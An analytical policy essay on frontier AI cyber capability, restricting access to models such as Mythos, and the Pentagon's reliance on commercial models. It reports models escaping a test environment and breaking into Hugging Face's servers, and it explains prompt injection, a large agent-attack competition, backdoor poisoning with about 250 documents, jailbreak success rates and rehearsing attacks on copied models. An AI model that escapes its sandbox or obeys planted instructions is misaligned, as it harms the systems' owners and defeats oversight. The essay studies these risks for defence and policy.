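*The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026) gives the best example of that difference. In July, models that OpenAI was testing for cyber ability, with their safeguards loosened, escaped their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face's security team had to reconstruct more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried commercial frontier models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because investigating an attack means showing the model the attacker's commands and code. The team then switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that it ran itself, and finished in hours a job that usually takes days.

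Ondrejka calls the problem "access asymmetry", because attackers use whatever works while American defenders have to go through authorisation, procurement, compliance and audit. A presidential memorandum of 5 June promised national security staff the most capable models "without delay", and he wants the people who defend American networks to have the same access. He also wants the government to build the AI test range that the memorandum ordered, with named owners, firm deadlines and procurement authority. He is chief technology officer of Onebrief, which makes planning software for military commands, and he declares a commercial interest in both proposals.

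He concedes that a responder reconstructing an exploit uses the same skill as the person who built it, and that an intruder could steal a verified defender's credentials. He therefore argues for verified access, and expects anyone proposing such a scheme to show that its benefits justify those risks.

The Hugging Face case only partly supports him. The obstacle was the safeguards on models that anyone could buy, so removing a vetted list would not have helped. The team also had a substitute that was free to download and did the job quickly. A military team could be much worse off, because few commanders would want to feed a defence network's logs to a Chinese model, even one running on their own machines. The claim that defenders can't use the attackers' substitutes is therefore more convincing for armed forces and their contractors than for most of the companies whose executives signed the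 June letter.

### Testing cheap models on the Mythos flaws

The claim that attackers have good substitutes rests largely on tests of small, cheap models. AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix software flaws, ran the best-known test within days of the Mythos announcement. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, its founder, Stanislav Fort, took flaws that Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos and gave them to much weaker models.

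The first was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that could give an outsider complete control of a machine. Fort isolated the faulty function, explained what it did and which of its inputs came from the network, and had eight models assess it in a single exchange without tools. All eight found the flaw. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and costs 11 cents per million tokens, compared with $25 per million input tokens for Mythos Preview. The second was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw. Finding it requires subtle reasoning about how a computer compares very large numbers. Only GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, solved the whole problem. Kimi K2 solved part of it, and Qwen3 32B classified the code as robust.

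A reader then gave one of the small models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function, and the model still reported a flaw. Fort repeated the check and published the results. Of six models he ran three times each on the repaired code, one identified it as safe every time and three never did. This considerably weakens the eight-out-of-eight result, because a model that calls nearly all code vulnerable will also flag real flaws.

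Fort had also done most of the search for the models. Spencer Whitman of the AI security firm Gray Swan told Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos*, that vulnerabilities are hard to find because they are "buried within millions of lines of code". Fort had removed those lines, and his questions often contained hints. He acknowledged that his results were an upper bound on what the same models would achieve in a fully automatic search, but replied that good software around the model, often called a scaffold or harness, would narrow the search.

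*Needles and haystacks* (2026), a study by Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tested five public models on two software flaws. The models were given the whole file containing each flaw and asked, in effect, to find the vulnerability. In eight attempts per model, none gave a fully correct answer for either flaw. The models did much better when shown only the faulty function, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified the FreeBSD flaw every time.

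AISLE's second test answered the objection better than its first did. In *System Over Model*, Fort describes a simple program that passes every file in a codebase to a cheap model. The model writes a briefing on the file, looks for flaws, and reviews its own findings over several rounds to discard false alarms. Fort ran it on the FreeBSD kernel, about 35,000 files and 7.5 million lines, and the whole project cost under $100. Hundreds of candidate flaws survived the review. His team examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from coding assistants, and found a number of real bugs, some of which FreeBSD's maintainers confirmed. One was a memory error about 26 years old whose severity was still undecided when he wrote.

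Nobody had told the models where those bugs were. Fort also tested GPT-5.4 again on the known FreeBSD flaw, with the whole file in view, and it found the flaw in all three runs. In Semgrep's test, the same model had missed it in six of eight attempts. The samples are small, the scoring differed, and AISLE wrote its instructions after the flaw was public. Even so, the comparison suggests that the scaffold made a large difference to the same model's results. But Fort expected his program to miss many of the subtler flaws that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and he did not report that it had rediscovered the OpenBSD flaw.

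All of this evidence concerns finding flaws. Fort did not test whether small models could build working exploits, and he accepts that a model like Mythos may stand apart there. Anthropic has the clearest figures. Opus 4.6 was given already-patched flaws in Firefox and produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times when the experiment was repeated.

This evidence supports wide access less strongly than advocates suggest. If cheap models can find most flaws, defenders can use them too, and restricting Mythos does defenders little harm. AISLE has said that defenders do not need powerful, expensive models. If only the best models can reliably build exploits, restricting them withholds what attackers want most. Defenders have some use for exploits, because a working exploit proves that a reported flaw is real and worth fixing first. But they need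 exploits less often than they need to find and fix flaws, as Fort himself points out.

### Nine planted flaws

Academic researchers have since tried to measure how much of the work the model does. For *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of about 550 lines, planted nine different vulnerabilities in it, and had a model with 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, search for them.

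The researchers tested the model with and without expert help. The assisted version combined the model with conventional tools, including software that searches code for suspicious patterns, test inputs the researchers wrote by hand, and a monitor that catches memory errors while a program runs. It found all nine flaws in about four minutes. For the autonomous version, the researchers removed the pattern search and the handmade inputs, and counted a flaw only if the model triggered it or pointed to the right line. The model triggered none of the nine flaws, but it pointed to the right line for two and correctly named the type of flaw for one of those.

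The perfect score doesn't show that expert attackers can do without frontier models. The researchers had refined their tools over five versions against the same nine flaws, so the tools were in effect fitted to the test. The pattern search and the handmade inputs accounted for seven of the nine. Only one flaw was credited to the model's own reading of the code, and another part of the system also found it. An early version scored 100 per cent by reading the answers from comments in the program. Riegler and colleagues state most of these limits themselves and treat the result as a case study. They never tried a larger model, so they don't claim that the tools matter more than the model in general. Their result does show that a single score for a model and its tools can be almost useless for judging the model.

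A study they cite is more worrying than their own when the attacker is a state. AgentFlow, a system that automatically redesigns the scaffold around a model, used an open-weight model to search a widely used web browser for flaws, running on 192 graphics processors for seven days. It found ten previously unknown flaws, none of them planted. The browser's maker confirmed all ten and rated two critical. That much computing power is beyond most criminals but well within a government's means.

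In their other experiment, Riegler and colleagues sent 225 automated attacks to each of two older models. An automated judge scored 40 per cent of the attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but one of the researchers read all of those responses and found no usable harmful content. For GPT-4o, the share with usable harmful content was 45.8 per cent. One reader's judgement is weak evidence, although three automated graders using a stricter test ranked the models in the same order. Officials can therefore learn little from a report of a jailbreak until someone checks what the attacker obtained. After the June order ended, Anthropic proposed a scale on which a jailbreak scores zero if a public tool gives an equivalent result with similar effort. If Anthropic was right about GPT-5.5, the jailbreak behind the order would score at or near zero.

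Despite their paper's title, Riegler and colleagues call restriction "necessary but not sufficient". They consider it necessary partly because a developer's own tests show only the least a model can do, and someone with better tools may get more out of it. Withholding the model is a reasonable precaution against that.

### The allies' complaint

Foreign defenders also have a complaint, because the June order was aimed at them. Companies in allied countries that used the models through the large cloud platforms lost access when everyone else did, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic, not the platforms. The order at first made no exception for allies. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president said publicly that Europe's governments could not rely on AI that another country could cut off without warning.

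They argue that getting the models back did not repair the damage. Allies now know that Washington can withdraw access within days, and they expect it to do so again. They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe then paid for its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. They write that the worst outcome for an ally in AI is to be "denied the frontier for defence while facing near-frontier capability in offence".

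American troops stationed abroad use allied ports, power grids and telephone networks, so a weakness in an ally's defences can delay an American deployment.

The immediate harm was probably small. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that older or open-weight models can handle much routine defensive work, such as sorting logs and reviewing code. The lasting harm is to planning, because a national cyber agency will hesitate to build its defences around a tool that another government can cut off. Woodward and Rogoyski propose that countries producing the models keep access open for allied cyber agencies, infrastructure operators and incident responders even when they restrict it for the public.

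### Less skilled attackers, and time

Even if nearly all of this is true, supporters of restriction can reply that most attackers are not experts. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, told Nolan that smaller models may match Mythos but need more technical skill, careful prompting and better tools, while models like Mythos could let much less skilled people carry out sophisticated attacks. The experiment with planted flaws supports this, since the small model triggered nothing without the parts that experts had built.

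Riegler and colleagues concede the point for the typical attacker, but they argue that governments write these policies against state-backed groups and organised criminals, who can build their own scaffolds. They add that others can copy a scaffold once somebody publishes it. AISLE has already released its scanning program for free.

They offer little evidence that states have so many experts, and the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic attributed to China is a reason for some caution about that claim. The state-backed hackers could have run an open-weight model in private. They instead used a product from an American company, whose monitoring caught them. Apparently they thought the better model was worth the risk. Open-weight models have improved a great deal since then, so the same group might choose differently today. A restriction probably still slows China and Russia somewhat and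 makes them use more labour, and it should hinder a state with fewer skilled hackers more.

The other reply is that restricting access gives defenders time. Riegler and colleagues also accept this, but they think it gives less time than the policy debate assumes, because within weeks a second developer's model came close to Mythos Preview in British government tests. Advocates of wide access add that defenders outside the vetted list must wait in the meantime for someone else's patch, which may never come for software that no company on the list maintains.

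In April, when Glasswing had about 50 members, security writer Bruce Schneier and David Lie argued in *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, published on Schneier on Security, that Mythos is probably weakest on software unlike its training material, such as industrial control systems and older embedded devices. An attacker who knows one of those fields well could make up for the weakness, while Anthropic's engineers lack the specialist knowledge to check such systems first. Military bases and weapons use a lot of this software. Schneier and Lie want structured access for academic researchers and for specialists such as control-systems engineers, rather than general release.

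On 27 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). In the open letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, they urged governments to expand trusted access programmes faster, especially for the suppliers of critical infrastructure.

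## Military dependence on commercial models, and the case that it is the greater exposure

Some critics worry less about adversaries' access to frontier models than about the armed forces' own dependence on commercial ones. American personnel now do much of their work with AI from a few companies, so a contract dispute, a corrupted model or a misleading document could slow them down even if no hostile state ever gains access to Mythos. In *The Pentagon’s AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), Michael Aaron Cody argues that adversaries need no superintelligence to exploit this dependence and "only have to wait for discipline to erode".

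### How much the forces use commercial models

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the armed forces in a strategy memo to become "AI-first". The memo set a target of deploying new models within 30 days of their public release. It also required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use", which prevented suppliers from adding limits of their own.

Most personnel access these models through GenAI.mil, a portal that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to service members, civilian staff and contractors. It started with Google's Gemini, and on 31 August 2026 the Pentagon added versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT and Starshield AI's Grok, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are allowed to handle data at Impact Level 5, the Pentagon's highest rating for cloud systems that hold sensitive but unclassified information. The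 ChatGPT version is meant for document-heavy work in planning, policy, logistics and administration. This work is unclassified, but the Department of War expects Chinese cyber forces to attack logistics first in a war over Taiwan.

James Mazol, a deputy under secretary, told a conference on 22 September that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when President Trump's second term began. They used models built by the Air Force's research laboratory and others. By the time of the conference, he said, 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Two days later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher number. Mazol's 1.7 million figure was probably out of date, because the Pentagon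 had already been using it in August.

These numbers do not measure how badly people would miss the tool. In office work, the dependence looks broad but still fairly shallow. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) cites one official who said that 20 minutes with Claude at home did the work of four hours on government systems, because GenAI.mil could not work inside an email inbox or connect to other programs. The same official could not build agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, although another official had said in April that staff had already made 100,000 of them.

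The military's dependence on commercial models is greater in targeting. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used Claude to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. Staff used the model through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir software platform. The tempo was more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Planners could still choose targets without Claude, as they did in 2003, but more slowly.

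Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has since said the department made a mistake by relying on a single model. In May eight companies agreed to put their AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*. Mazol said that frontier models would go onto the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes, which hold some of the most closely guarded information.

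Trump signed the directive named in that fact sheet's title, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on 5 June. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until early October, to change their purchasing rules so that they could quickly bring in the most advanced models from several vendors. The stated aim was to close the gap between what the public can use and what national security staff can use. Contracts must also ensure that, without the government's knowledge and approval, no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that forces depend on. Agencies are to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against these policies, though they may grant exceptions for up to a year.

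NSPM-11 also orders common testing methods and baseline security practices, but on the same 120-day deadline. The timetable does not require testing to improve before purchasing speeds up.

Vinh Nguyen, the former NSA official who signed the June letter against the export order, says in Nguyen and Horowitz, *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, that the underlying problem is that the government is among the largest customers of a technology it "cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from". He sees NSPM-11 as an attempt to gain leverage over the suppliers through contracts and to hedge by using several rival vendors.

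### How supply stopped in 2026

Anthropic's terms for national security work barred the government from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February Hegseth gave Amodei three days to accept all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day Hegseth publicly ordered the supply-chain risk designation. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and on 6 March the department's chief information officer ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days. These dates come from the court's opinion, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

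Hegseth had relied on two laws, and Anthropic (2026) challenged him in two courts, which have so far disagreed. In California, Judge Lin suspended one designation in March and ruled it unlawful in late August. She found that Hegseth had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising the government. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), she also noted that the Pentagon kept seeking work with Anthropic after the designation, which she thought inconsistent with a real fear of sabotage.

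The D.C. Circuit heard the challenge to the other designation. In April it refused to suspend the designation because it did not want judges to manage how the department obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the order quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Judge Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work the department considered authorised, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

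Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the government in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in November, so the Pentagon can keep excluding Claude under one law even though a judge has found that its use of the other was illegal.

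The majority's reasoning also raises a problem for the Pentagon's use of other companies' models. At the July hearing in California, government lawyers called AI models "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If the department can't inspect Claude for a hidden refusal, it can't inspect Gemini, ChatGPT or Grok for one either. Google, OpenAI and Starshield AI have given the department less reason to suspect them, but good relations with a company would not stop a disgruntled employee or a foreign agent inside it.

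On 10 September Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. The 180-day period had ended on 2 September. The Pentagon therefore needed more than six months to replace a supplier on its own timetable, and an enemy would not give it that much notice. Michael also said that Maven had switched months earlier, and that its users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster. He had an interest in saying this, but if he is even roughly right, the forces lost time and money rather than any lasting ability.

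In mid-July, the Air Force wrote to many of the largest contractors that all the software they used for weapons and control systems had to be free of Anthropic products by 1 September, or they would put all their Pentagon business at risk. Within a month, the same companies heard that they could disregard the instruction for now, according to *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* (2026). A contractor that ignored the letter would have avoided weeks of needless work replacing and retesting software. That experience could make companies slower to comply if they ever have to remove a model because an enemy really has compromised it.

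The National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon agency that spies on foreign networks and protects American ones, never fully adopted the ban. In April it was using Mythos Preview while the Pentagon argued in court that Anthropic's tools endangered national security, according to Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist*. Senior NSA officials argued that without Mythos it would be far harder to find and patch vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems.

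The Commerce Department's June directive was aimed at foreigners, but it also took Mythos 5 away from parts of the NSA. Some analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose access, although the agency may have kept limited use of earlier versions, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*. An official told The Economist's defence editor that the agency's red teams, which attack American networks to find weaknesses before an enemy does, had also lost access.

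A week before the directive, NSPM-11 had promised tools that nobody could take away. But its contract rule guards against companies and adversaries, and the NSA lost access to its model because of another government department. These interruptions are good evidence that dependence can hurt the forces, but each began with a decision in Washington, so they are much weaker evidence that a foreign state could cause the same harm.

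A foreign state would have to stop supply some other way, most obviously by cutting or flooding the connections to the commercial data centres that run the unclassified models. It would struggle to do this to a copy that the military holds on its own premises, on an isolated network. The supplier can't easily switch off such a copy either, though it can stop sending updates.

Supply could also fail without a dispute or an attack if computing power ran short. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told the September conference that the spread of AI into everything "scares me, mainly because of capacity". A shortage would probably hurt most in the first days of a war, when every headquarters would want the models at once.

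### Hostile text and poisoned training data

A language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text, and it cannot reliably tell one from the other. Someone who writes a document that the model will later read can therefore include instructions that the model may follow, a technique called prompt injection. Intelligence work is unusually exposed because analysts summarise foreign websites, intercepted messages and captured papers, many written by people who want to deceive the analysts. A planted instruction might make a model that only writes summaries leave out a warning, and it might do more harm if the model is an agent that can send messages or edit records.

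Hostile text also gets past the isolation that keeps outsiders from reaching most weapons and classified networks, because staff bring documents into these networks to read as part of their job.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest public test of this weakness, a competition to make 22 AI agents break their rules in 44 realistic settings, for example by handing over data without authorisation. Contestants submitted 1.8 million attacks, and more than 60,000 worked. The researchers then ran the most effective attacks against 19 leading models. Nearly all of the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were only slightly safer, if at all, and attacks that worked on one model often worked on others.

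Even at a success rate of about 3 per cent, 100 attempts would succeed at least once about 97 per cent of the time if each attempt were independent of the rest.

The result is less alarming for armed forces for two reasons. Contestants entered some of their attacks directly into the chat, but a foreign spy has no account on GenAI.mil. Contestants could also see whether an attack had worked and adjust the next one, while someone who plants a sentence in a captured document may never learn how the model responded. The exact numbers are probably out of date, because the agents date from 2025 and developers have since trained newer models to resist such attacks.

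An adversary could also interfere earlier, by planting text in a model's training data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed in documents that taught the models to produce gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. About 250 such documents were enough at every size, even though the largest model had learned from more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

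Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker must control some percentage of the training data. Even a tiny percentage of a frontier model's data would be an enormous amount of text, but anyone can publish 250 web pages.

The experiment falls far short of sabotaging a military system. Gibberish is easy to notice, and training a model to misjudge one type of ship while otherwise behaving normally would probably be harder. The largest model tested had less than 1/200 as many parameters as Kimi K3. Developers also filter their data and train their models further before selling them, which may remove some planted behaviors.

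The finding matters more when the armed forces adapt a model to their own needs. This later training, called fine-tuning, uses far less data, and Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern when they poisoned it. Military fine-tuning would draw on recent material from the places where the forces expect to fight, such as sensor readings, broadcasts and captured documents. Some of that material would come from adversaries, who have the best reason to poison it.

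A poisoned or easily misled model would also give the same wrong answer to every user. Ordinary software has this problem too, as the Ivanti flaws showed, but engineers can usually find the faulty line and patch it. With a model, they may know only that it behaves oddly in some situations. They can quickly filter its inputs or switch to another model, but retraining takes much longer.

Cody is more concerned with the users. He cites research in which people disclosed more to a conversational program than to a person or a questionnaire, and cases of military enthusiasts posting restricted documents on a video game's forum to win arguments about weapons. Among 1.7 million people with a convenient chat tool, some will paste in things they shouldn't. Pentagon officials have also warned that a model could combine unclassified facts into an answer that amounts to classified information. An intruder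 who got into the portal would find the material already collected and summarised. Cody concedes that no catastrophic breach has followed the rollout, so his case rests on how people tend to behave rather than on anything a foreign service has done.

### An opponent with a copy of the model

Distillation could give an adversary something close to the model that American forces use. In *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, Elbaum (2026), a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that adversaries don't need to break into the Pentagon's systems if they can copy the commercial models underneath. He points out that the military has to adapt and connect a new model before it gains anything from it, so a rival who copies the public version may catch up before that work is finished. As evidence he cites a popular leaderboard on which the gap between the best American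 and Chinese models fell from 17 per cent in 2023 to 2.7 per cent, though he admits that nobody can say exactly how much of this is due to distillation.

Elbaum's argument is about a lost lead, but a copy of the model would also let an adversary rehearse, which he does not discuss. The adversary could test thousands of false reports on its own computers, with no developer watching, until it found the kind that leads the model to mistake a decoy for a missile launcher. It could then use only that kind in the field. This would remove much of the disadvantage of the spy who never sees the results.

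How well it would work depends on how closely the copy resembles the model the forces use. The models on unclassified systems are probably very similar to the public products. A Pentagon official said that the department had recently integrated a version of Gemini within four days of its commercial release, which is enough time to move a model to secure servers and change its standing instructions, but hardly enough to retrain and retest it. The Pentagon's announcement advertised "a familiar commercial experience" for ChatGPT users. An adversary might not need distillation, since an ordinary subscription would let it study much the same model, though the developer might notice.

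A distilled copy is a poorer stand-in than the public product. It learns to imitate a model's answers but may not share the odd mistakes that an attacker most wants to find. The competition results suggest that this matters less than defenders might hope, because attacks carried over between models from different companies that had not been distilled from one another.

Classified systems are harder to imitate. Maven combines a model with sensor feeds, databases, software rules and people who check the output. An adversary who rehearsed an attack on the model alone would leave out nearly all of this. A planted report that fools the model might still fail because a satellite image contradicts it. The adversary would learn how the model generally behaves, which is useful, but would have to guess how the whole system behaves.

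Elbaum's main remedy is for the Pentagon to tune frontier models on fresh data from each theatre and to get exclusive use of new ones for a period before their release. This would widen the difference between the military and public versions, and the tuning would make attacks rehearsed on the public version less reliable. But tuning takes time, and Elbaum says the Pentagon's testing can't keep up with the pace of updates. A department that wants each new model within 30 days will often have to choose between the newest version and one it has properly tuned and tested. It would also have to keep poisoned material out of the theatre data.

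### Whether several vendors reduce the danger

NSPM-11 and Michael both treat more vendors as the answer to dependence. More vendors clearly help against a single company's refusal. The Pentagon could sustain its dispute with Anthropic partly because OpenAI, Google and others were ready to sell to it. But it still needed half a year to move the classified work, so a contract with a second vendor is only a partial backup unless the forces have already connected that vendor's model to their systems and practised with it.

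How much it helps to use several models when one may be misled depends on what the attacker wants. Suppose, for illustration, that a piece of hostile text has a 30 per cent chance of fooling each of three models, independently of the others. The chance that it fools all three is under 3 per cent, so an office that put every important question to all of them would nearly always notice a disagreement if any were fooled. But an attacker who wants to steal a secret that all three models can read needs to fool only one, and the chance of fooling at least one is about 66 per cent.

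So using more vendors helps protect the accuracy of an answer if people compare the models, but it puts secrecy at more risk if every model sees the same files. Comparing three models also triples the computing each question needs, which adds to Stanley's concern about capacity. Real models are not independent either, because developers train them on much of the same public text with similar methods. This may be why the contestants' attacks so often worked on more than one model.

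Each vendor also brings its own staff, software updates and connections, and an intruder can try to get in through any of them. Cody makes this point about GenAI.mil's growth from one model to three. The Pentagon could limit the danger by giving each model access only to the data its task requires, but the models would then lose some of the convenience people use them for.

Using more AI vendors does not protect the military from failures in the resources those vendors share. The companies compete for the same advanced chips and rent space in the same kinds of data centre, so a shortage of computing power or a long power cut could affect several of them at once.

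### The Pentagon's case for speed

The Pentagon sees adopting AI too slowly as the larger danger. Hegseth accepted in his January memo that moving too slowly is riskier than using models that do not behave exactly as intended. NSPM-11 blames earlier rules for slowing adoption and for "dangerous dependencies on single vendors", while competitors built their own military AI with little human oversight. In September the Pentagon's AI chief called a slowdown "unilateral disarmament". The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, wrote in August that America's military edge may depend on how fast it adopts AI.

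An army that needs a week to produce a plan will be at a disadvantage against one that needs a day, and the targeting in Operation Epic Fury shows that AI can change the pace of a real campaign. But the number of targets does not measure how many were the right ones. Kane and Chaudhry ask whether the Pentagon can evaluate a model before deploying it, and the Pentagon has not yet given a convincing answer. Speed helps a commander much less if staff have to redo the work because nobody trusts the output.

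A better argument for adoption comes from the NSA officials who wanted to keep Mythos. The case for giving defenders good models also applies to the Pentagon's own networks. Refusing commercial AI would leave the old flaws in place and give up the fastest way of finding them. The models the department built for itself and used before GenAI.mil would have been a poor substitute. On this argument, protection against intruders justifies some dependence on commercial companies.

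The argument also counts against the Pentagon's own conduct. A recently departed senior official used the same phrase, "unilateral disarmament", for the idea of shutting down the NSA's use of Mythos. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, asks in his half of the Nguyen and Horowitz assessment how the country benefits from depriving itself of one of the world's leading AI companies. If delay is as dangerous as Hegseth says, a dispute about two contract terms was a poor reason to spend half a year moving classified work from one supplier to another.

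I don't think the critics have shown yet that dependence is the greater exposure. The interruptions of 2026 harmed people's work, but the US government caused them and could reverse them. Experiments show that hostile text and poisoned data can mislead commercial models, but nobody has publicly shown a foreign state using either against an American military system. By contrast, Volt Typhoon did break into American infrastructure. The balance could change quickly if the military let agents act on sensitive networks without a person checking the result, because a planted instruction could then do damage directly. This worry is more than theoretical because there are plans to put frontier models on secret and top-secret networks.

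### China and the American allies

China's forces also rely on commercial models. Reuters reported in October 2025 that it had found mentions of DeepSeek, one of the country's leading AI developers, in a dozen procurement notices that Chinese army bodies issued that year. DeepSeek's main models are open-weight, so the army can run its own copies without fear of being cut off. The weakness is that American intelligence agencies can download the same weights and rehearse attacks on them as often as they like. Those weights would match the army's models more closely than a distilled copy could match an American model. This advantage shrinks if the Chinese army alters its copies heavily.

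China's supply problem is hardware. Experts quoted in *U.S. military wants AI dominance. Feuds and China may thwart it* estimate that China is perhaps six months or less behind the United States in the most advanced models, but probably years behind in making the semiconductors that run them. Chinese commanders have little reason to fear that DeepSeek will refuse an order, but more reason to worry about a shortage of chips.

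American allies have the least control, as the June directive showed. Britain's counterpart to the NSA has said that it has access to Mythos through the country's AI Security Institute. That privileged access still depends on decisions by a foreign company and a foreign government. An ally could switch to open-weight models for some of the work, but the strongest of those are Chinese. Running one on its own computers would protect the ally from a sudden cut-off, but it would have to consider what the developer, or the Chinese state, might have trained into the model.

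## Whether these models could break into and disrupt defence networks

Much of the argument over who should have frontier models depends on whether the models can use their skill with software to damage the networks that armed forces rely on, and the evidence for that is mixed. On 11 June 2026, the day before the Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic, Senator Mark Warner told a Senate committee that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems ...". If Warner was right, the security executives who called the Mythos models "not uniquely good" a few days later badly underrated them.

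### The NSA test

Warner said the information came from General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and US Cyber Command. On 23 June a US official, speaking anonymously, gave Associated Press a more cautious account. The official said Anthropic and US intelligence agencies had run a joint test through Project Glasswing. Mythos identified certain vulnerabilities in highly sensitive systems within hours, but the official added that this did not mean it could exploit them in that time. The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test*, points out that this was a red-team exercise on the agencies' own systems and that nobody claims an outsider broke into any system.

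Neither account is good evidence by itself, because Warner was passing on what a general had reportedly said and the official would not speak on the record. The official's correction doesn't rule out that Mythos exploited the flaws a day or a week later, and it neither confirms nor denies "almost all". Still, finding a flaw is different from breaking into a system, and only Warner's account includes a break-in.

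The details that would settle the matter are not public. The agencies may have tested Mythos against live networks or copies of them. A copy is safer to attack, but it has no real users and perhaps nobody watching it. It is also unclear whether the agencies supplied source code, where in the network the model started, how much its human operators helped, and whether the flaws were serious or new. Riegler and colleagues argue that offensive ability is a property of the model, the software around it and the test method combined. On that view, nobody can attribute the result to Mythos without knowing the software and test method.

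Whether Mythos had access to source code could matter a lot. If it was given the code of the NSA's classified programs and a team of engineers to help, the exercise was a very fast code review. That would be valuable to the NSA, but a foreign intelligence service doesn't normally have that code. But classified networks also run plenty of ordinary commercial and open-source software, which a foreign service can study for as long as it likes.

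Even the official's cautious account implies that some of the most sensitive American systems, despite good maintenance and secrecy, contained flaws that a commercial model could find quickly. But the agencies gave the model access to those systems, whereas an adversary would have to gain access on its own.

### Simulated company networks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures single skills with capture-the-flag tasks, in which a model must exploit a weakness in a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded 73 per cent of the time on expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Figures of 68.6 per cent for Mythos and 71.4 per cent for a rival also circulate. AISI averaged only five runs per model, and a different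 set of runs or tasks could easily move a score by a few points. The difference between the two Mythos figures therefore matters little, and the rival's lead of about three points is weak evidence that it was better.

Real intrusions require a sequence of many steps, so AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attack and defence. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. A later version finished in 6 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*. By July, the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and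 the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten, as Woodward and Rogoyski report.

A higher token limit would probably have raised the April scores. AISI stopped each attempt at 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still improving up to that point. That many tokens would cost $2,500 to $12,500 at the model's list price, a trivial sum for an intelligence service.

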